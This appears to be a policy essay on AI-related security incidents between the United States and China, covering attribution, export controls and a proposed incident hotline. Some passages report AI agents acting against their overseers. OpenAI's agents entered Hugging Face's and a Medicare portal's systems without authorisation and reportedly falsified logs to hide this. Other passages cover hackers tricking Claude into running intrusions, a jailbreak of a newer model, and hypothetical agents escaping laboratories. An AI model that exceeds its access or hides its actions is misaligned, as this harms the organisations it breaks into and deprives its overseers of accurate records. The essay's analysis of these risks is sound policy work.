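The published evidence shows much more about what the agent did than about who directed it. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, noted that the company did not explain how it had identified the hackers. Anthropic also did not publish internet addresses or malicious files that outsiders could have used to check the claim. It may have had good reason, since such details can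 help hackers hide, but readers had to take the attribution on trust. The day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said that the balance was shifting towards automation but that people still directed key parts of the operation.

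Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence". His denial is almost no evidence either way, because the ministry answers most such accusations like this. Ten weeks earlier, another spokesman responded to a joint warning about a different hacking campaign by saying that China always opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025).

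American legislators mainly asked for information. In late November, Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). The letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited him to a hearing on 17 December about AI, quantum computing and cloud services. CyberScoop reported that lawmakers used the letter to commend Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, and that they wanted to know how policymakers and AI companies could respond.

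The US government does not seem to have announced any sanction or export control over GTG-1002. On 8 December, less than four weeks after the disclosure, Trump instead said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are far more powerful than the ones it had designed for the Chinese market, to approved customers in China. He had agreed a trade truce with Xi at the end of October. Blaming a rival's government therefore did not lead to tougher policy in this case, but governments have long tolerated a good deal of spying, and nobody reported that the hackers had damaged anything.

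When American officials act against Chinese hackers, they often use criminal law. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a contractor whose clients included China's security ministry and armed forces. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) notes that human engineers built the contractor's tools years before anyone thought of giving the job to AI agents.

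Lee also argues that attacks like GTG-1002 will become harder to trace, because the makers of Chinese models do not report criminal use of them. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after turning to DeepSeek and other open models. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 in detail because the hackers used its service. If they had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, no developer would have had records of their activity.

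### DeepSeek's success

DeepSeek, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. It was the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

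Like Sputnik, the DeepSeek release harmed nobody but caused alarm because it showed what a rival could do. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also said that cheaper methods could be a good thing. Senator Josh Hawley, who later opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, proposed banning trade in AI technology with China, but his proposal did not become law. Several American agencies and states barred the DeepSeek app from official devices.

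Australia did the same on 4 February, about two weeks after the release, although it had no evidence that DeepSeek had broken into anything. After OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, ministers ordered a review and planned new rules. The contrast between the two responses is weak because the DeepSeek ban applied only to government devices and came mostly from worry about where a Chinese company would keep Australian data.

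Americans drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek about export controls. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips. Nvidia designed these chips to comply with the first American restrictions, and Washington banned them a year later. Critics took the model's success as proof that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to learn to manage with less. Amodei replied that the release made strict controls more important. Both sides had held these views before DeepSeek became widely known.

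### The accusation of copying

OpenAI claimed within days that DeepSeek might have copied its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks, made a broader accusation. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that they accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had sent their requests by several routes to gain unauthorised access and had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. (Z.ai had made the model that Hugging Face used in July to analyse the attack by OpenAI's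 agents.)

The agencies said only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not imply that Beijing ordered the copying, so this is a much weaker charge than Anthropic's claim that a state had sponsored GTG-1002. The alleged offence is also milder. The companies allegedly broke the terms of service of products they had paid for, but the agencies did not accuse them of stealing the models' weights. The victims lost part of a commercial lead, which matters a good deal to a government that regards the lead as a strategic asset.

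China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said American companies distil models too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also rejected the accusation but said China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should cooperate more.

The advisory imposed no penalty, and the accusation did not stop the two governments from announcing their dialogue on AI and the channel for incidents 17 days later. It may still lead to something harsher. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers worry Washington will restrict or ban their open models, steps American policymakers have discussed.

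### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American company, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. It switched them off for every customer instead of sorting customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

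The order followed a discovery about the model, not an attack. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around its safeguards. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone could make Fable 5 look for weaknesses in software. It said the government had given only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards.

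Nobody in these accounts blamed China for the flaw, and the order applied to Canadians as well as Chinese citizens. It was also a poor fit for the problem, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Officials most likely restricted foreigners because they wanted to act quickly and export law already gave the Commerce Department power over what foreigners can obtain. Another possible reason is the government's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, but the dispute seemed to be easing by June, so it is hard to say whether it affected the order.

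### The November chip rule

The chip rule of 16 November 2026 was aimed mainly at China. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy the best ones could rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the output of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies there.

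A scandal explains the timing of the US remote-access rule better than any AI incident does. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had acted too late. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce agency, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation.

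The idea of restricting China's remote access to U.S. computing long predated the scandal. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the House of Representatives had already passed a New York Republican's 2025 bill on remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Lawyers called the rule "long-awaited" in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's total computing power by the end of 2026.

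*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the chip export rule with growing concern about AI's use in hacking and in designing biological weapons. That concern may have helped the rule win support, but its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from countries such as China to train advanced models. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion".

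### Would the controls have come anyway?

If events blamed on China drove American policy, the controls should have become tighter after each one. Setting the events among the main decisions on chips shows no such pattern:

| Date | Event or decision | Effect on China's access to chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to weaker chips | Tighter |
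| Mid-January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system and stricter checks on customers | Tighter on paper |
| 20 January 2025 | **DeepSeek releases R1** | |
| April 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20, made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration declines to enforce the worldwide system | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| 13 November 2025 | **Anthropic discloses GTG-1002** | |
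| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Looser |
| 8 September 2026 | **Advisory on distillation** | |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Tighter |

The Biden administration published stricter checks on customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), four days before DeepSeek released R1. The October 2023 rules already aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make chips that the bureau called "critical for military advantage". Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as a steady expansion, "albeit in fits and starts".

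DeepSeek's release is the event most likely to have changed policy. Within days of the market's fall, Trump's officials were discussing limits on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which they imposed in April. But Biden's officials had already considered such limits, and Trump reversed them within three months, so the release probably brought the decision forward without changing the direction of policy for long.

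Relations with Beijing explain the reversals better than the events do. Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Leaders who want a deal can evidently hold back a measure that is ready, even while their agencies accuse the other side. This supports the alternative explanation that the chip controls would have come anyway, though an earlier plan doesn't prove that officials would have carried it out on the same date or in the same form.

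The June order fits that explanation less well. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called it a reversal. The administration had declined to enforce the worldwide system, which included a control on the weights of certain models, and the November rule formally removed it. So an administration that did not want a general export control on AI models restricted two of them three days after their release. Of the restrictions in this period, the June order has the clearest link to a specific discovery about AI, and that discovery concerned an American system.

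### An accident at a Chinese laboratory

A disaster caused by a rival's uncontrolled system would differ from all of these events. In GTG-1002 the system was American and did what its users had tricked it into doing. DeepSeek's model worked as its makers intended, and engineers carry out distillation deliberately. The losses were secrets, share value and part of a commercial lead. These events therefore offer little guidance on what State A would do after hospital patients had died.

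The closest case would be an agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory and damages computers in the United States. In 2023 Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the think tank CNAS warned in *Foreign Affairs* that China was "flirting with AI catastrophe". They attributed the danger to the government's great ambitions for the technology, its lax attitude to technical risk and its record of mishandling crises. They compared the danger with Chernobyl.

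The accidents that became public in 2026 were American instead. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because China may have had unreported accidents. Thorbecke expects trouble from Chinese agents eventually. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and its industry has been putting considerably more resources into agents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke mentions no Chinese agent that has broken into another organisation's systems as OpenAI's did.

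After such an accident, American officials would already have the means to put the laboratory on the trade blacklist, ban its models or cut off more computing. If China's leaders admitted the accident quickly during a trade truce, Trump might not use those measures, just as he did not after GTG-1002. But that choice would be much harder to defend after deaths in American hospitals than it was after the theft of files.

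The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 is a useful precedent because Beijing said it was a weather airship blown off course and Washington did not believe this. Thorbecke recalls that the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and that Beijing declined the call. American forces shot the balloon down on 4 February, the secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing, and within a week the Commerce Department had blacklisted six Chinese organisations. The visit went ahead in June. Later that month the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the country, but still called it a spy balloon. Washington could examine the wreckage, whereas the best evidence about an escaped AI agent would be on servers in China.

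Thorbecke points out that the new incident channel would help only after something goes wrong, and she wants companies and researchers to share safety information directly. An engineer at Moonshot could perhaps warn American developers about an escaped agent before either government knew of it. Such contact is harder to arrange now that the FBI has publicly accused Moonshot of malicious copying.

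## What happens while the cause of an AI incident is unknown?

In November 2026 a series of computer failures hit hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, several banks and the National Security Agency. They also halted air travel across the United States, disrupting more than 18,000 flights. The national cyber director lost his job. BolNews' *White House Fires Cyber Chief Amid Outages* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying there was "zero evidence" that the failures were connected and that "we are not under systemic attack". The top US intelligence official blamed maintenance and technical changes. Cybernews' *White House cybersecurity chief “fired” following tech outage chaos* cites experts who thought companies had probably been hurrying to patch weaknesses, which AI tools now make easier to find.

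A government can face a frightening failure without accusing a rival, but Washington had two advantages here. Most of the affected systems were American, and their engineers could check what they had recently changed. Trump was also meeting Xi that month, which gave him little reason to look for a Chinese culprit. In the grid case, State A's engineers might find an agent in the control software on the first night and still not know who sent it.

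### Why an AI agent is hard to trace

Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits, such as reused code, favoured servers, working hours and mistakes typical of one language. An AI agent can write new code for every target, work all night and change languages. It may also tamper with the evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents inside Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI had its own records of the test, but State A would have no such records.

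The agent may also have acted without orders. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. He had launched it from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin. Intent is even harder to establish with an agent that chooses its own steps than with Morris's program, which followed fixed rules, because a researcher, a spy or a saboteur might all tell the agent to look for weaknesses in A's grid. A government that wanted to be able to deny an attack could give an agent a broad goal and few limits.

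Location is a poor guide too. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified American military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators had traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had coached them. State A might find its agent on a rented server in an uninvolved country. It would need that country's help to read the server's records, and the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

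Investigators might also try to identify the model behind an agent from the way it writes. Distillation makes this less reliable, because a distilled model can pick up the original's style. If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies distilled Claude and GPT, an agent that writes like Claude may be running on a model that Anthropic did not make.

Investigators who know the cause may still be unable to prove it publicly. The FBI named North Korea within a month of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, but it withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources, and many independent experts doubted the claim. A's best evidence might come from spying on B's networks, and A would lose that access if it published the evidence. Similarly, B's leaders would have to open a laboratory's records to their main rival to prove that an AI agent had escaped.

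### The Maine and the anthrax letters

The American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 men. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans sympathised with the rebels. The ship's captain asked in his first telegram that the public suspend judgement until he could report further. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, wrote privately the next day that he believed the Spanish had sunk the ship by treachery, though he doubted anyone would ever find out for certain. The *New York Journal* blamed an enemy and offered $50,000 for evidence to convict the culprits.

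The US Congress voted $50 million for defence on 9 March 1898, before the navy's court of inquiry had reported on the explosion of the USS Maine. The court concluded later that month that a mine beneath the ship had set off its ammunition, but it could not say who was responsible. Spain had proposed a joint investigation, but Washington refused. Spain's own inquiry found that the explosion had begun inside the ship. By the end of April, the United States and Spain were at war.

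American engineers exposed the wreck of the USS *Maine* in 1911, and a second navy board again blamed an explosion outside the hull, though in a different place. In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover published a study that found no evidence of a mine and identified a coal bunker fire as the most likely cause. A computer study for *National Geographic* in 1998 left both explanations open. Nobody has shown that the Spanish government ordered an attack, and it had strong reasons to avoid a war with the United States.

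The explosion was only one cause of the war, since Washington was already pressing Spain over its brutal campaign in Cuba. But the court's finding that a mine caused the explosion made the case for war easier to argue, even though the court did not identify who had laid it. Similarly, State A's investigators could prove that an agent caused the blackout, and the public could take this as proof against State B.

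Anthrax letters postmarked in New Jersey on 18 September and 9 October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The sender wrote as though he were a Muslim militant, and the letters came just after the attacks of 11 September, so many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. Senator John McCain said on television in October that there was some indication the anthrax might have come from Iraq. A television network then reported that the spores contained bentonite, an additive it linked to Iraq's weapons programme. The White House disputed the report, and later tests found no bentonite.

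Scientists had meanwhile identified the spores as the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research. The FBI investigated scientists in the United States, spending years on Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher. The government later exonerated him and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

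Fear of anthrax helped the US government make its case for invading Iraq, though the letters were not the reason for the invasion. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell held up a small vial at the UN Security Council and recalled how little anthrax it had taken to shut the Senate in 2001, but he did not claim that Iraq had sent it. Annual spending on civilian biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars to several billion. Some of that money paid for more laboratories that handled dangerous germs. The FBI eventually traced the letters to a laboratory of that kind.

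The Ames finding helped because American scientists had the spores and did not need a foreign government's permission to test them. The FBI still took about seven years to name Ivins, and by then the United States had been at war in Iraq for more than five years.

### What a warning from the rival is worth

This example shows how much a message from State B could change A's view of the blackout. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real frequencies. Suppose A's president considers an attack and an accident equally likely. In 60% of accidents, B would warn that one of its agents had escaped. It would send the same warning in 20% of attacks, hoping to pass the attack off as an accident.

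In 100 such blackouts there would be 50 accidents, and B would warn A about 30 of them. B would also send false warnings in 10 of the 50 attacks. Of the 40 warnings that A receives, 10 are false, so a warning lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to 25%. A hears nothing in the other 60 cases, and 40 of those are attacks, so silence raises the probability to 67%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

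P(attack | warning) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

Changing B's habits changes the value of its messages:

| Illustrative case | B warns in accidents | B warns in attacks | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 60% | 20% | 25% | 67% |
| False warnings are common | 60% | 50% | 45% | 56% |
| Checks deter most false warnings | 60% | 5% | 8% | 70% |
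| Developers detect accidents slowly | 25% | 20% | 44% | 52% |

If B sends false warnings in half of its attacks, a genuine warning does little to reduce A's suspicion, because B would warn A almost as often when it had attacked as when it hadn't. A's initial suspicion matters too. If A's president is already 80% sure that B attacked, the warning in the starting example lowers that only to 57%, so the president still thinks B probably attacked.

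Verification can make lying harder. B's first message could include a hash of the agent's logs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The hash would reveal nothing about the logs' contents, but inspectors who read the logs later could tell whether B had altered them since sending the message, though not whether B had forged them beforehand. B could also tell A how to stop the agent. This would be much more convincing than an apology, because an attacker would be reluctant to end its own attack.

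If warnings sent over a line are reassuring, silence on it becomes more alarming. In the starting example, A receives a warning 40% of the time and hears nothing 60% of the time, and the probabilities of an attack in the two cases, weighted by those frequencies, average to the original 50%. Better checks make the problem slightly worse because they raise the probability of an attack after silence from 67% to 70%. B's officials therefore need to be able to say that they have seen the blackout and are still looking for the cause. That would be weak evidence of innocence, but A would know that somebody was answering.

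B's government also cannot warn about an accident that its companies haven't noticed. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its records. If developers in B are that slow, B's silence should barely change A's estimate of the chance of an attack, as the last row shows. But A's president may not know how slow they are. If the president wrongly expects warnings after 60% of accidents, the estimate would be 67% instead of 52%. If A had decided to retaliate above 60%, it could go to war because it overestimated how well a company in B monitors its software.

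Timing also affects how credible a warning is. If B reports an escaped agent before the blackout, it gives up the surprise that an attacker would want. The same report is weaker evidence of an accident once A has traced the agent to B, because an attacker would then also have good reason to claim that the agent had escaped.

### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel that could carry such warnings. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' announcements, which differ only slightly apart from the name they use for the technology. The White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue on risks and benefits and would hold the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing said they had agreed to establish it and would hold the exchange "in" November. In both announcements, the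 governments separately promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which they had yet to set up.

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "AI". If officials disagree on what to call the technology, they may also find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident.

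The idea of an emergency line for AI predates the break-ins of July 2026, so OpenAI's accidents may have helped the proposal along but did not produce it. Xi and his foreign minister seemed to want such a line when they met Biden in California in November 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The same article reported on 11 May 2026 that officials had been quietly discussing reviving the idea before Trump's visit to Beijing, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says Trump and Xi agreed during that visit to start official talks on AI, the first in more than two years.

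Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel on which each government would alert the other to serious incidents. This is narrower than the communication channel in the September text, which could also carry questions and complaints. Bessent said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

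By late November, neither government seems to have announced that the line was working. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the White House statement gave no starting date or explanation of what information each side would share. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters on 20 November that they were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". In September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) said nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

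### What counts, who answers and who tells the government

Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Others suggested very different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

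Under Triolo's threshold, Washington would have to warn Beijing if an agent like OpenAI's got into a Chinese statistics portal. Officials might then exchange so many messages about minor intrusions that they stop reading them carefully. Chan's threshold would keep the line for emergencies, but a warning that comes only after a hospital has closed would be less credible, because an attacker might send one too. As a reasonable compromise, technical staff could exchange brief notices of any intrusion across the border, and senior officials could call one another about dangerous ones.

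Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction matters for a government's later response, but officials in State A could not apply it on the night of the blackout. A rule for using the channel would have to depend on what people can see immediately, such as an agent inside a power station's controls.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not named the people who will answer calls on the channel. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier official talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while China's supporting agencies included the science ministry and the internet regulator. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent worked on the channel in the preparatory meetings. Each agency would bring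 different knowledge to a call. A diplomat may not understand the AI agent's logs, and an engineer may not be allowed to discuss them with a foreigner. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Sisson wants the two leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

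A message can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, weeks after notifying Russia and other countries. The notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars, who took the rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, apparently for the first time in an alert, before the rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

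The American and Chinese governments also need information from AI companies. Triolo argues that each government needs rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home before the two can agree on when to notify each other. American rules don't yet do this well. A California law passed in 2025 generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It counts the loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. If an agent quietly got into a Chinese power company's network, the incident might not meet that definition, and any report would go to the state, not the federal government.

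Companies have reasons to delay reporting an incident even when they have a duty to report it. A developer may not know for days whether an alarm is real, and its lawyers may fear that an early report will help someone sue. It may also hesitate to tell Washington if Washington might pass the news to Beijing. A promise not to use early reports as evidence of guilt would make companies more willing to send them, though it would also protect some careless companies.

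### Earlier hotlines and accident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had travelled dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October. One long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in full. The hotline carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and made translators less likely to make mistakes in a hurry. The memorandum that created it designated it for emergencies but did not define an emergency or require either side to use it.

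The two countries went further in September 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The country whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, when either could create the same risk.

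The word "unexplained" is useful for AI because it means the duty to warn applies before anyone has found the cause. The agreement also requires a side that sees something strange on its radar to warn the other. In the grid case, this would mean A telling B about the agent at once instead of waiting to see whether B confessed. The agreement has no inspections, but each side already watched the other's missiles by satellite. Neither government can see the other's AI laboratories as well.

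| Arrangement | Trigger | Duty to warn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, which leaders judge for themselves | No |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war | Yes |
| Nuclear accident notification convention, 1986 | Radioactive release that may cross a border | Yes |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | "AI incidents", with no published definition | None announced |

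The United States has also had direct lines to China for years, and reports of unanswered calls are the strongest reason to doubt that another line would help. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the island without permission. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but American officials later said that their calls to Chinese counterparts went unanswered for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

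One common explanation is that Chinese officials would not speak until their leaders had agreed on what to say. If so, a new telephone number would not help much, but written instructions agreed in advance might. A duty officer could then acknowledge a message without first asking Beijing's leaders. The silence in 2001 did not lead to a conflict. Diplomats negotiated the crew's release through ordinary channels, helped by a carefully worded American letter of regret.

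After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon, saying that the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Washington wanted the crisis line to work because relations were bad, but Beijing treated a conversation as something the United States had to earn. Some Chinese officials have also long compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage reckless driving, because they think the lines encourage American forces to take risks when patrolling near China's coast.

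This objection may be weaker for AI. The United States chooses to send ships and aircraft near China, so Beijing can hope to discourage it by making an accident more frightening. Beijing cannot discourage an escaped AI agent this way, and the next one might come from a Chinese laboratory.

### Would either side believe a message?

In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off Sinai. Officials in Washington did not know at first who was responsible, and some feared it was the Soviet Union. Israel then admitted to the attack and said it was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were heading for the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw those aircraft approaching Egypt might otherwise have thought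 the United States was joining the war.

This is the best precedent for the argument that an AI channel could prevent a misreading. The LaRoche article that raised the problem of reassuring a rival after an agent's intrusion calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". If B called during the blackout, it could at least tell A that it was also trying to stop the agent, and A's engineers could test any instructions B sent.

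Carter's use of the hotline in December 1979 went much worse. The line worked, but the exchange damaged relations. When Carter protested the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help, though Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government. Carter publicly called the explanation false and said the exchange had changed his opinion of the Soviet leaders.

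Soviet crews following the American fleet in 1967 could see where Johnson's aircraft went, so they could check his message even though the two governments had plenty of reasons to distrust each other then too. Carter, by contrast, already had evidence that Brezhnev's account was untrue. A warning from B about an AI agent would be closer to Johnson's message if A could check it within hours, for example by using B's instructions to shut the agent down. A would have little reason to believe B if it offered only an assurance about what its officials had intended.

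China's conduct in the 2024 Geneva talks suggests how distrust could keep useful information out of the AI channel. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally viewed American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". If China reported an accident, American officials would learn what a Chinese model could do and might respond with more export controls. American developers could fear that sharing details of a breach would help Chinese hackers repeat it. Each side would then be tempted to report only what the other already knew.

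Some people who doubt that the two governments can do much more still think talks are useful. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations allow, but that dialogue could help both sides understand the risks. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

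Regularly exchanging notices about minor incidents could help more than a summit promise. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have used nuclear risk reduction centres to exchange thousands of notices, mostly about missile launches and arms-control inspections. Most were routine and many were easy to check, so each side could learn how reliable the other's notices were. China and the United States could begin with small accidents that have already ended, such as an AI agent that entered a public website and copied nothing important. If one country had sent 50 such notices over several years and the other had found 48 of them accurate, the recipient's president would have some basis for estimating how often the sender's warnings are false, although the sender might be more honest about small accidents than about a blackout.
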